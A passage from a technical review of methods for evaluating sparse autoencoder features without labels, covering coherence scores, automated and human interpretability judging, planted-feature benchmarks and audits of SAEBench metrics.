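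The method rescales the activations of feature *k* so that they run from 0 to 1. The weight of a pair of pictures is the product of their two rescaled activations, *r*ₙₘ = *a*ₙ*a*ₘ, and the score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different pictures:

MS = Σ *r*ₙₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *r*ₙₘ

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature that responds to few pictures could never score close to 1, but many do in the results, so the experiments presumably used the weighted average.

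Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of parrots and 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture. Each pair's weight is the product of its two activations, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. The score is the weighted average similarity, 0.75. If the feature's activation on the ruler picture were also 1, the score would fall to 0.35.

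Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. Each question showed the 16 pictures that most strongly activated each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79.0 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 93.5 per cent when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9 but only 55.7 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, so a small difference in score only weakly predicts which set people will choose.

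They then scored features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The best raw neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature of an autoencoder no wider than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and the best feature of one 64 times as wide scored 1.00 in every layer.

Much of this gap may come from how the score treats features that are always active. Rescaling turns a typical raw activation into a middling positive number, so almost every pair of pictures gets a substantial weight, and the score approaches the average similarity of two random pictures. A raw neuron whose strongest pictures all show parrots could still score near zero. A perfect score can also be misleading, since a feature in a very wide dictionary may respond to only two nearly identical photographs. The comparison across all features is more informative. At equal width, about 90 per cent of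 the autoencoder's features scored higher than the original neurons, and the overall distribution of scores improved with width only up to four times the layer's size.

Coherence can also rise when an autoencoder merges two factors that it should separate. For example, pictures that activate a "red triangle" feature resemble each other more than pictures that activate a "red" feature, which may show cars, flowers and traffic lights. A feature that encodes only horizontal position would probably score close to zero, because objects on the left of a picture have nothing else in common.

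Monosemanticity Scores also depend on the outside encoder, so they are comparable only if they come from the same one. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between pictures in a collection of natural photographs was 0.07 with the image network DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP. CLIP's average is high because the vectors it produces all point in roughly similar directions. A feature that responded to pictures at random would therefore score about 0.07 with DINOv3 and about 0.52 with CLIP. The scores of actual autoencoder features followed the same order.

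### Replacing the encoder with the autoencoder's own features

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs neither an encoder nor labels. It represents each picture by the set of autoencoder features active on it. A feature counts as active when its activation is above its average in training. The similarity of two pictures is the number of features they share divided by the number active on at least one of them. A feature's score is the average similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of pictures that activate it.

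The assumption is that a feature with one meaning consistently appears with the same other features. For example, a feature for bird wings should often occur with features for beaks and feathers.

Across 18 autoencoders per image model, the rank correlation between the Tversky score and the Monosemanticity Score ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3 features and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP features. This fits the view that CLIP distorts the encoder-based score. One DINOv3 feature responded to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food; its Monosemanticity Score was about 0.3, but its Tversky score was only 0.05.

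Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predict the effect of removing features. They trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's features, set the four most important features for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. For CLIP, this drop correlated at 0.86 with an autoencoder's average Tversky score and at 0.65 with its average Monosemanticity Score. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.89 for DINOv3 and 0.62 and 0.75 for BLIP2, so the new Tversky score was clearly the better predictor only for CLIP.

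Sparsity could explain part of these correlations. If two pictures each have ten active features and share one, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. If they each have 64 active features and share one, it is 1/127, or 0.008. A sparser autoencoder therefore gets higher Tversky scores even when the number of shared features is the same, and removing four of its features also deletes a larger part of what it represents.

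More seriously, the score conflicts with the definition of a disentangled representation, in which factors vary independently. Suppose ten features are active on every picture. A perfectly clean "red" feature occurs with all kinds of objects, so two red pictures may share nothing else and have a similarity of 0.05. Two pictures of birds may share wings, beaks, feathers and two other features, for a similarity of 5/15 = 0.33. An autoencoder with five copies of the "red" feature would also reach 0.33, although its features would be no cleaner. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that features can be active together for such uninformative reasons. They suggest checking how much the original network's activations vary across the pictures that activate a feature.

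Other monosemanticity scores avoid this problem by using concept labels. The Feature Monosemanticity Score measures how well features predict a labelled concept and how much adding or removing features changes the prediction. Another score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much distributions differ, to compare a feature's activations on inputs with different labelled concepts.

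### Stability during training

Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, also compare models trained from different seeds, but over the whole course of training. They assume that settings which lead to disentangled models also lead to similar training histories across seeds.

The method records the decoder's hidden activations for a fixed set of pictures after each pass through the data. The decoder is the part of a variational autoencoder that redraws a picture from its features. The method then builds a table of similarities between different pictures at the same point in training and between the same picture at different points. A mathematical decomposition places the tables from all seeds in a common space, where maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart two runs are. A setting ranks well if the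 average distance between its runs is low.

On dSprites, Holtz and colleagues varied the penalty strength and the number of features. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 with three supervised scores when they used 25 seeds per setting, and 0.54 to 0.60 with five seeds. It was also slightly better than the supervised scores at predicting how quickly a simulated agent learned a clustering task (a correlation of −0.59, compared with −0.48 to −0.56). These figures resemble those for UDR, but they come from one dataset of simple shapes.

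Holtz and colleagues also report that runs were most stable with four features, which they take to be the true number of factors in dSprites. Duan and colleagues count five, because horizontal and vertical position vary independently. The stability experiment did not include models with five features, so its result is weaker support than it appears.

The method's main weakness is that it does not measure individual features. Its similarities depend on the distances between activation vectors, which a fixed rotation leaves unchanged. Two decoders whose hidden layers differ only by a rotation would therefore get identical tables, even if one had a neuron for each factor and the other mixed them all. The UDR score would fall under such a rotation. Training dynamics can help to choose settings, but they are only indirect evidence that any particular feature is separate. A setting under which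 every run learns almost nothing might also look very stable.

### What a small number of labels adds

A few labels can provide the information that all these methods replace with assumptions. A researcher can train many models without labels, score each with a supervised metric such as MIG or DCI on a small labelled sample, and keep the best. Locatello found that labels for as little as 0.01 per cent of a dataset can be enough to choose a good model. For dSprites, which has 737,280 images and five factors, that is about 74 labelled images, or 370 factor values.

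Scores computed from so few examples are unstable. They can still separate good models from bad ones if the differences are large, but they are less reliable for choosing between two models of similar quality.

Labeling also compares well with UDR in the effort it takes. UDR with five comparisons needs at least six seeds per setting, so a search over six settings requires training at least 36 models. Someone who labels 74 pictures still has to train several models, but does not need them to agree with each other.

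Holtz and colleagues added noise to the factor labels in dSprites and compared the resulting MIG scores with those from correct labels. The correlation was 0.86 at the mildest of three noise levels and 0.67 at the worst. Their label-free ranking reached a correlation of 0.69 with MIG when they trained 25 seeds per hyperparameter setting. The 0.67 and 0.69 are different kinds of correlation, so the comparison is loose, but very noisy labels seem to be about as informative as a label-free score that requires many extra training runs.

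A small number of labels is enough only if someone knows which factors to label. A person can label the shape and position of a drawn figure in 74 pictures, but nobody can write a similar list of factors for the million features of a language-model dictionary. A small sample of text would also contain no examples of most of the rarer features.

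## Language models and lay participants as judges in place of experts

A judge without a list of factors can still look at the inputs that activate a feature and decide whether they have anything in common. This takes less knowledge than naming the factors, so researchers give the job to language models, which can judge thousands of features, or to lay participants, who can compare pictures without special knowledge.

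### Describing a feature and testing the description

Automated interpretation uses one call to a language model to describe a feature and another to test the description. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and others soon used it on the features of sparse autoencoders.

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and record the feature's activation on every token. Select texts that activate it, either the strongest or a sample from several levels of strength.
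2. Show these texts to a language model, often with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description, such as "units of measurement".
3. Give only the description and some new texts to a second call, which predicts how the feature responds. In *simulation*, it predicts the strength of the activation at each token. In *detection*, it predicts whether any token in a text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether a highlighted token does.
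4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations, for example by counting the correct ones.

*Glyph* (2026) applies this to clinical data. For each feature, a language model receives 20 samples that activate it strongly and 20 that barely activate it, and writes one sentence about what characterises the first group. The comparison group keeps the model from describing what all patients have in common. The model then receives the sentence and a shuffled set of samples, half of them from the first group, and has to sort them.

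The score depends on the description as well as the feature. Suppose a feature responds to all units of measurement, and the test uses ten texts that activate it, five with weights and five with lengths of time, and ten that do not. With the description "units of measurement", a perfect predictor gets all 20 right. If the first call was given mostly weights and produced the description "units of weight", the same predictor misses the five lengths of time, and the score for the same feature falls to 75 per cent.

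A mixed feature can also score well. The neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text would be easy to predict from a description that listed all four.

*FADE* (2025) proposes four measures covering the quality of a feature's description, the feature's response to the described concept, and the feature's effect on the network's output. According to the paper, methods that rely on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. It also found that larger language models and more examples produced better descriptions, so any score depends partly on the model that wrote the description.

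Another problem is that one description can fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from two small language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 places. A detection score does not fall when features share a label, because "plural nouns" may predict each of the 101 features well.

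McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that compares each feature with its neighbours, for example the eight other features active on the most similar sets of texts. The evaluator collects pairs of texts in which one text activates only the feature and the other only a neighbour. The judge must tell from the feature's description which text activates the feature. If the description fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test.

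Features in different layers can reasonably share a label, because a network may represent the same thing, such as plural nouns, in every layer. The ten features labelled "she" are a more serious concern for disentanglement because they all come from the same representation. Either many features carry one factor, or the label omits what distinguishes them.

### Judging without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, evaluate features without using descriptions of them. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that do not, even if the person cannot put the difference into words.

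Their main test, *intruder detection*, shows the judge five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and have their active tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted. The judge must identify the intruder, and a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activations, and the feature's score is the average accuracy over all tenths.

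Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and did the task themselves for 105 features. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average and 78 per cent on the strongest tenth. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, which were mostly higher.

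The people in this comparison were researchers who knew what autoencoder features tend to look like, so the comparison is weak evidence about lay judges. The choice of language model also matters. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores.

*Example embedding scoring* takes less computation. It uses a small network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, then measures how reliably a new activating passage lies closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. Paulo and Belrose had to train the network for this purpose, which raised the score's correlation with the human scores from 0.42 to 0.78.

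On the same 105 features, the correlation with human scores was 0.77 for fuzzing, 0.75 for intruder detection by a language model, and 0.48 for detection. With so few features, the first two can't be ranked against each other or against embeddings, at 0.78. Fuzzing relies on descriptions, so this experiment does not show that dropping them makes scores more accurate. The reason to drop descriptions is that it leaves fewer choices to make, such as how many examples to show and how to word the request.

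A feature that mixes concepts can also score well on intruder detection. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and a perfect judge looks for the passage that resembles none of the others. If all four activating passages share a concept, or if they split two and two, the judge finds the intruder. If they split three and one, two passages resemble none of the others, and the judge has to guess between them. The chances of these three cases are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, so the judge is right 75 per cent of the time. This is higher than the average score of the features that Paulo and Belrose judged.

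A variant of the test checks whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a feature only marked the presence of one concept, the judge would have to guess and would be right about 20 per cent of the time. A larger Llama model picked out a weakly activating passage from four of the most strongly activating ones 51 per cent of the time. Many features therefore either measure the degree of something or respond to different things when they are weakly active.

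### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested features by having people use them to reconstruct pictures. Their method suits networks that generate a picture from a short list of features, such as variational autoencoders. The participant sees a target picture and a second picture with one slider for each feature, and moves the sliders until the two pictures match closely enough. This is easier when each slider changes only one property, such as position, size or shape, because adjusting one property then doesn't disturb the others.

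One experiment used dSprites and Sinelines, a collection of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave. Both datasets have five true factors. For each dataset, Ross and colleagues recruited 15 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person used a variational autoencoder, a plain autoencoder and a model whose sliders were the true factors. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds. The table shows how many targets they completed.

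| Model | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

This order matches the models' DCI and MIG scores. In a small study where participants talked through what they were doing, one person noticed that two sliders of the variational autoencoder moved the shape "in the diagonal way". This is the same rotation as in the disc example, but of horizontal and vertical position instead of size and brightness.

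Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task on the same models, with another 60 people. Participants saw example pictures with low, medium and high values of one feature, then assigned a new picture to one of these groups. This did not reliably separate good models from bad ones. In one version on Sinelines, people were right 81 per cent of the time with the plain autoencoder and only 65 per cent with the true factors. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching them was trivial, whereas phase, one of the true factors, was hard to judge because a wave looks almost the same at its lowest and highest values. Participants in the small study said they matched pictures by eye without trying to understand the feature. The same problem may affect any test based only on whether examples look alike, including intruder detection.

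A further experiment used handwritten digits, for which nobody has a list of true factors. It had 105 participants, 15 for each of seven models. Ross and colleagues report that the task separated methods that researchers widely believed to give more interpretable features from those believed to give less interpretable ones. They excluded anyone who completed none of the seven targets, which left 88 per cent of participants for one model but only 42 per cent for another, a plain autoencoder with ten features. This probably makes the reported differences too small, because it removed the people who struggled most.

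Giving participants a slider for each feature is practical for five or ten features but not for tens of thousands. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations instead of images, so participants could not directly see the effect of moving a slider.

### Choosing the picture that fits

Psychophysics experiments, which measure how people perceive things under controlled conditions, can test features one at a time. A participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a neuron and nine that hardly activate it, then chooses which of two new pictures also activates it strongly, so guessing is right half the time. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine image models, and found that larger models were not easier to interpret.

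Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to compare neurons with directions from a dictionary. They selected 80 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and found a matching direction for each neuron. Their three experiments had 481 participants, who gave 16,835 answers.

1. Take the 300 pictures that activate the neuron most strongly.
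2. Record the activations of the neuron's whole layer for these pictures, and approximate them as sums of ten directions. Neither the directions nor their weights can be negative.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest for the 300 pictures.

Each participant judged 40 neurons or 40 directions. In all the experiments, people recognised the right picture more reliably for directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 seemed easier to understand than VGG16 only when people judged directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, a sign of more superposition.

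Colin and colleagues also identified a semantic confound in the earlier experiments and added a control for it. For example, if the pictures that activate a neuron most all show dogs and those that activate it least show buildings, people can choose the new picture with a dog without noticing which pattern the neuron responds to.

The experiments are good evidence that such directions give more coherent sets of pictures than neurons do, but weaker evidence that the directions are disentangled. A direction that combined colour and shape could also do well in these experiments, as it can on coherence scores.

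Klindt and colleagues put the cost of the human answers in *Scale Alone* at 12,000 dollars. They replaced the participants with a program that chooses the new picture most similar to any of the nine strongly activating ones. Its choices agreed moderately with people's for the early layers of ResNet50 (AUC up to 0.71) but less well for later layers. In this simulation, clustered directions again did better than neurons, whether the program compared colour, visual structure or category.

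Klindt and colleagues also analysed recordings from 159 neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces. Clustered directions matched the features of variational autoencoders trained on faces more closely than single neurons did. Directions that did well in the simulated task also tended to correspond closely to one feature of a disentangled model. This is a rare direct comparison of disentanglement and readability, but it had no human participants.

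A harder task is to predict where in a new picture a feature will be active. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested people on this task with sparse autoencoder features. Activity was consistently harder to predict for features from self-supervised and foundation models, which learn from broad data and usually without category labels, than for features from supervised models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) added a test of whether people can describe a feature accurately.

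### Finding known anatomy again

Scientists may want features for things nobody has named yet, in which case a judge has no right answer to recognise. One substitute is to hide what experts already know, extract the features, and check whether the features recover it. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this with fish and butterflies in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*.

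For the fish, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, for about 56,300 photographs. They then took about 4,600 other photographs in which people had marked ten body parts, such as the head, the eye and the dorsal fin, and found the single feature that best predicted each part. They scored each match by average precision, which is 1 if the feature is always more active on the part than anywhere else. The mean score over the ten parts was 0.54, and seven parts had a feature that scored at least 0.3. Parts that took up little space in the photographs were much harder to find.

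On everyday scenes with labelled objects, a basic sparse autoencoder reached an average precision of 0.22, compared with 0.09 for principal component analysis and 0.03 for clustering. Part of the autoencoder's lead over principal component analysis may come from the number of candidates, because the best match was chosen from 16,384 autoencoder features but at most 1,024 principal components. Clustering had as many candidates as the autoencoder, but only one could be active at a time.

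The butterflies belonged to two species, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, whose subspecies often look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by *selectivity*, which measures how well a feature separates two subspecies. It is 0 if the feature does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. A feature that is more active on the *erato* butterfly in 90 per cent of pairs has a selectivity of 0.8. Calculating selectivity requires only subspecies labels, which are task labels.

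One of the researchers, an expert on these butterflies, examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of subspecies. In each pair, three to five of these features, including the highest-ranked, matched traits that biologists already use to tell the two subspecies apart, such as the position of a red patch on the forewing. An expert was still needed, but the ranking reduced the number of features to examine from thousands to 15.

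Rediscovering known parts is good evidence that a method can find real structure without labels, but it tests only the features that match a part on the list. In the fish experiment, that is at most ten features out of thousands, and the others could be clean, mixed or meaningless without changing the result. The known parts are also unrepresentative. People named fins and eyes because they are easy to see, while undiscovered traits are probably rarer or subtler, and the method did worst on rare parts. Its success rate on known parts therefore probably overstates how well it finds unknown ones.

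If a highly ranked butterfly feature matches no known trait, it may reflect a new trait or an artifact of the data, such as a difference in how people photographed the two subspecies. Only a new investigation could determine which. Beattie and colleagues present their method as a tool for proposing candidates and leave actual discovery to future work.

### Descriptions that data can refute

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites the view that automated descriptions are only hypotheses about what a feature represents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such hypotheses for Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

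Jedryszek and Crook sampled 141 usable features from a dictionary of 2,048 and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an intruder test with stretches of 33 residues. Claude reached at least 50 per cent accuracy on 17 of them. The test cost about 29 dollars. At the same rate, testing the whole dictionary would cost roughly 420 dollars, and testing a dictionary of a million features would cost about 200,000 dollars.

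Small details of the set-up had large effects. On 20 features known to detect single amino acids, the judge was right 17 per cent of the time when limited to 16 tokens of output, but 97 per cent of the time with 512 tokens. The highlighting could also reveal the intruder. When Jedryszek and Crook highlighted random residues in the intruder, a rule using only the highlighted positions found it 80 per cent of the time. They therefore copied the positions from other examples of the same feature, which reduced the rule's accuracy to chance. Paulo and Belrose also highlighted random tokens in their intruders, so their judges may have had a similar clue. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) deals with structural shortcuts in the data researchers use to score descriptions.

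Even with this correction, the judge did little more than compare amino acids. Over 5,640 trials it was right 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.3 per cent for a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids. Sixteen of the 17 successful features also passed under the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the real examples, the judge did no better than guessing. Its instructions were to start with the amino acids, which probably made this worse.

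A separate language model call then described each of the 17 features in one sentence, and Jedryszek and Crook turned the sentences into predictions. For example, "fires on zinc-coordination residues" predicts that the active residues lie at zinc-binding sites unusually often. They checked the predictions against Swiss-Prot, a database with expert annotations, and compared the active residues only with other residues of the same amino acid. Otherwise a feature that detected every cysteine would seem to detect zinc binding, because cysteines often bind zinc. All the claims about amino acids held, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. The language model had seen some annotations while writing the descriptions, but the same claims held when the proteins it had seen were left out.

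These checks also show a weakness in scoring features by agreement between training runs. Features that reappeared with other seeds passed the intruder test more often, but the features for zinc binding and for a specific three-residue motif mostly did not reappear. Keeping only stable features would have discarded some of the most specific biological findings.

### Features without a name

A judge can give high scores only to patterns it recognises. A language model relies on what it learned in training, and a lay participant on what is visible. Elhage and colleagues imagined that AlphaFold might contain a feature for a chemical structure unknown to science. A language model would probably describe such a feature badly and give it a low score.

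Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing new words for the machine's concepts. As a first demonstration, they introduced one new word that let them control the length of a language model's answers and another that made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so it is still unknown whether the approach works for an unfamiliar concept.

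Paulo and Belrose reply that a judge can find an intruder without putting the pattern into words. This helps with patterns that are easy to see but hard to name, though not with patterns the judge cannot see at all. Because people mostly scored higher than the language model, Paulo and Belrose conclude that the model was not finding convoluted patterns that people miss. That is reassuring for anyone who wants features that people can understand, but it also suggests that both judges would reject a feature whose pattern neither could recognise.

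Ranking features by a measured quantity, as in the butterfly study, avoids this problem as long as the unknown concept is related to that quantity. Checking features against data can also correct a judge's mistake. One of the zinc features in Boltz-1 failed the intruder test with a score of 42 per cent, but its active residues were concentrated at zinc-binding sites. Jedryszek and Crook could establish this only because experts had already recorded those sites in Swiss-Prot.

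## Checking the scores against known truth, repeated runs and random networks

Most hidden layers have no expert record like Swiss-Prot, so researchers can't compare a score directly with the true features. They can still test the score in cases where they know how it should behave. If they build artificial activations from features they chose, a good score should rank autoencoders by how well they recover those features. If they calculate the score several times for one autoencoder, the results should barely differ. A score meant to detect learned features should be low for an untrained network.

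Much of this testing concerns SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited its main measures of quality:

- *Sparse probing* trains a linear probe on the few features that best distinguish two classes of text. The standard version uses five datasets, and a newer version uses 113 tasks, following Kantamneni and colleagues.
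- *Automated interpretation* has a language model describe each feature and checks the description by detection.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts from a biased probe. For example, a probe may learn to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man. The test sets the features most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of four professions, then removes the features that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three. Losses of 0.30 and 0.05 give a score of 0.25.
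- *RAVEL* edits facts. It replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it assigns to Parisians. The main score averages success at these two things.

### Planting the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 planted directions in a space of 768 dimensions. For each activation, the program does the following:

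1. It draws a bell-curve number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how common a feature is. A threshold of 2, for example, switches a feature on in 2.3 per cent of cases.
2. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.
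3. It gives every active feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a fixed vector.

An average activation has about 34 active features. The most common features are active in up to 40 per cent of activations and the rarest in 0.05 per cent. The planted directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a direction and its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap to a similar degree.

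The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 features, a quarter of the number planted, because researchers assume that real language models also contain more features than any dictionary can hold. Researchers then use two measures to compare it with the planted features.

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different planted direction to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities. If size and brightness were the planted directions in the disc example and an autoencoder learned *u* and *v* instead, each pair would have a similarity of 0.71, so the MCC would also be 0.71. Random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.15 at most.

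The *F1 score* measures how closely the inputs that activate a learned feature match those that activate its planted counterpart. If the planted feature is active on 80 inputs and the learned one on 100, including 72 of the 80, then precision is 72/100 = 0.72, recall is 72/80 = 0.90, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.80.

The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the planted labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. Autoencoders with more active features missed fewer occurrences of the planted features but produced more false alarms.

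The experiment also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with poor features. A matching pursuit autoencoder chooses its features one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what remains of the activation. It had the highest explained variance of the five designs, but its MCC and F1 were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the planted directions overlap more, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

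They describe the benchmark as a lower bound. It plants the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real network. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will work, because a real network may store some concepts in ways other than single directions, and nobody knows how much hierarchy or correlation the planted features should have.

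The results depend heavily on which structure is planted. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with the same number of features. When some planted features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent of the planted directions, while the other three, including the Matryoshka version, recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent and a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 3 of the 3,200. The Matryoshka design, which was the best of its group on hierarchical data, was therefore among the worst on independent data.

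### Which scores follow the planted truth

Chanin used the SynthSAEBench data to test the scores themselves. He trained 35 autoencoders, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added three deliberately damaged ones and an oracle. The oracle's directions are the 4,096 most common planted features, and its feature values are exactly right. He then built artificial versions of the SAEBench tests. A sparse probing task might be to predict whether planted feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are active together.

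Some tasks were negative controls because they involved planted features outside the 4,096 most common, which the autoencoders had little capacity to learn. An autoencoder should not get a higher score for features it does not contain. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the 35 trained autoencoders.

| Score | Features used or removed | Correlation on common planted features | Correlation on rare planted features |
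|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one planted feature per task | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, one planted feature per task | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of planted features | 16 | +0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

With 35 autoencoders, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction. Sparse probing passes the test reasonably well. It separates autoencoders poorly when the probe may use 16 features and the task concerns a single planted feature, because almost every autoencoder then scores above 0.99 even though their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. A plausible reason is that a probe with 16 features can rebuild a planted feature from mixtures, as a deep decision tree can.

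With ten features removed, TPP is unrelated to MCC where the two should be related, and it rises with MCC where they should be unrelated. SCR looks acceptable at ten features, except that it scored the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. At 500 features, SCR tended to rank better autoencoders lower.

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the planted data. SCR's correlation with MCC was +0.90 on one variant and −0.10 on another, a difference he considers too large to be due to chance. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the individual correlations are imprecise. The negative control for sparse probing also weakened. Its correlation with MCC rose to about 0.7 when the rare features were active more often or varied more in strength, probably because some learned features were correlated with the rare ones.

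These tests did not include automated interpretation or RAVEL, because planted features have no names and the setup has no language model to edit. The agreement of those two methods' scores with a known truth is therefore untested in this setting.

### Known attributes in a real network

For some tasks, part of the truth about a real network is known. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task in which every prompt follows a template, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name of the recipient, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Because a program fills in the template, the attribute labels are exact and need no manual annotation.

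Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a supervised dictionary, whose features correspond to attribute values by design. They first checked that this dictionary describes the network's computation well, because labels that are correct for the prompt may not match what the network represents. They then used it as the standard for judging sparse autoencoders in three tests.

The *reconstruction* test replaces the network's activations with the dictionary's version of them. It then measures how much more likely the network still makes "Mary" than "John", as a difference in log probabilities. A companion test removes the reconstructed part and checks whether that difference disappears.

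The test of *control* checks whether editing features can change one attribute, for example from Mary to another name. A search picks some active features to remove and some to add from a prompt that contains the new name. The edit is good if it changes only a few features but has nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. The search may pick different features for each prompt and doesn't depend on what any feature means, so it does not penalise a dictionary for dividing the task in an unfamiliar way.

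The *interpretability* test uses an F1 score to measure how well the prompts that activate a feature match a group of prompts defined by the attributes, such as all those with Mary as the recipient.

The sparse autoencoders found interpretable features but performed worse than the supervised dictionary, particularly in controlling the network. Autoencoders trained only on prompts for this task needed fewer feature changes per edit than those trained on general text.

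Makelov and colleagues also observed two failures. In *feature occlusion*, the autoencoder learned only one of two relevant concepts because the other had a slightly smaller magnitude in the activations. In *over-splitting*, it split a concept with only two values into many features without a clear meaning. Both also appeared in simple artificial models, so they may occur beyond this task. They matter for label-free scores because a dictionary can omit an occluded concept entirely and still contain many coherent features.

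The main limitation is that the evaluation covers only one narrow task in one small model. People also chose the attributes, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation could miss a useful dictionary that divides the task differently.

### Repeated evaluations of one autoencoder

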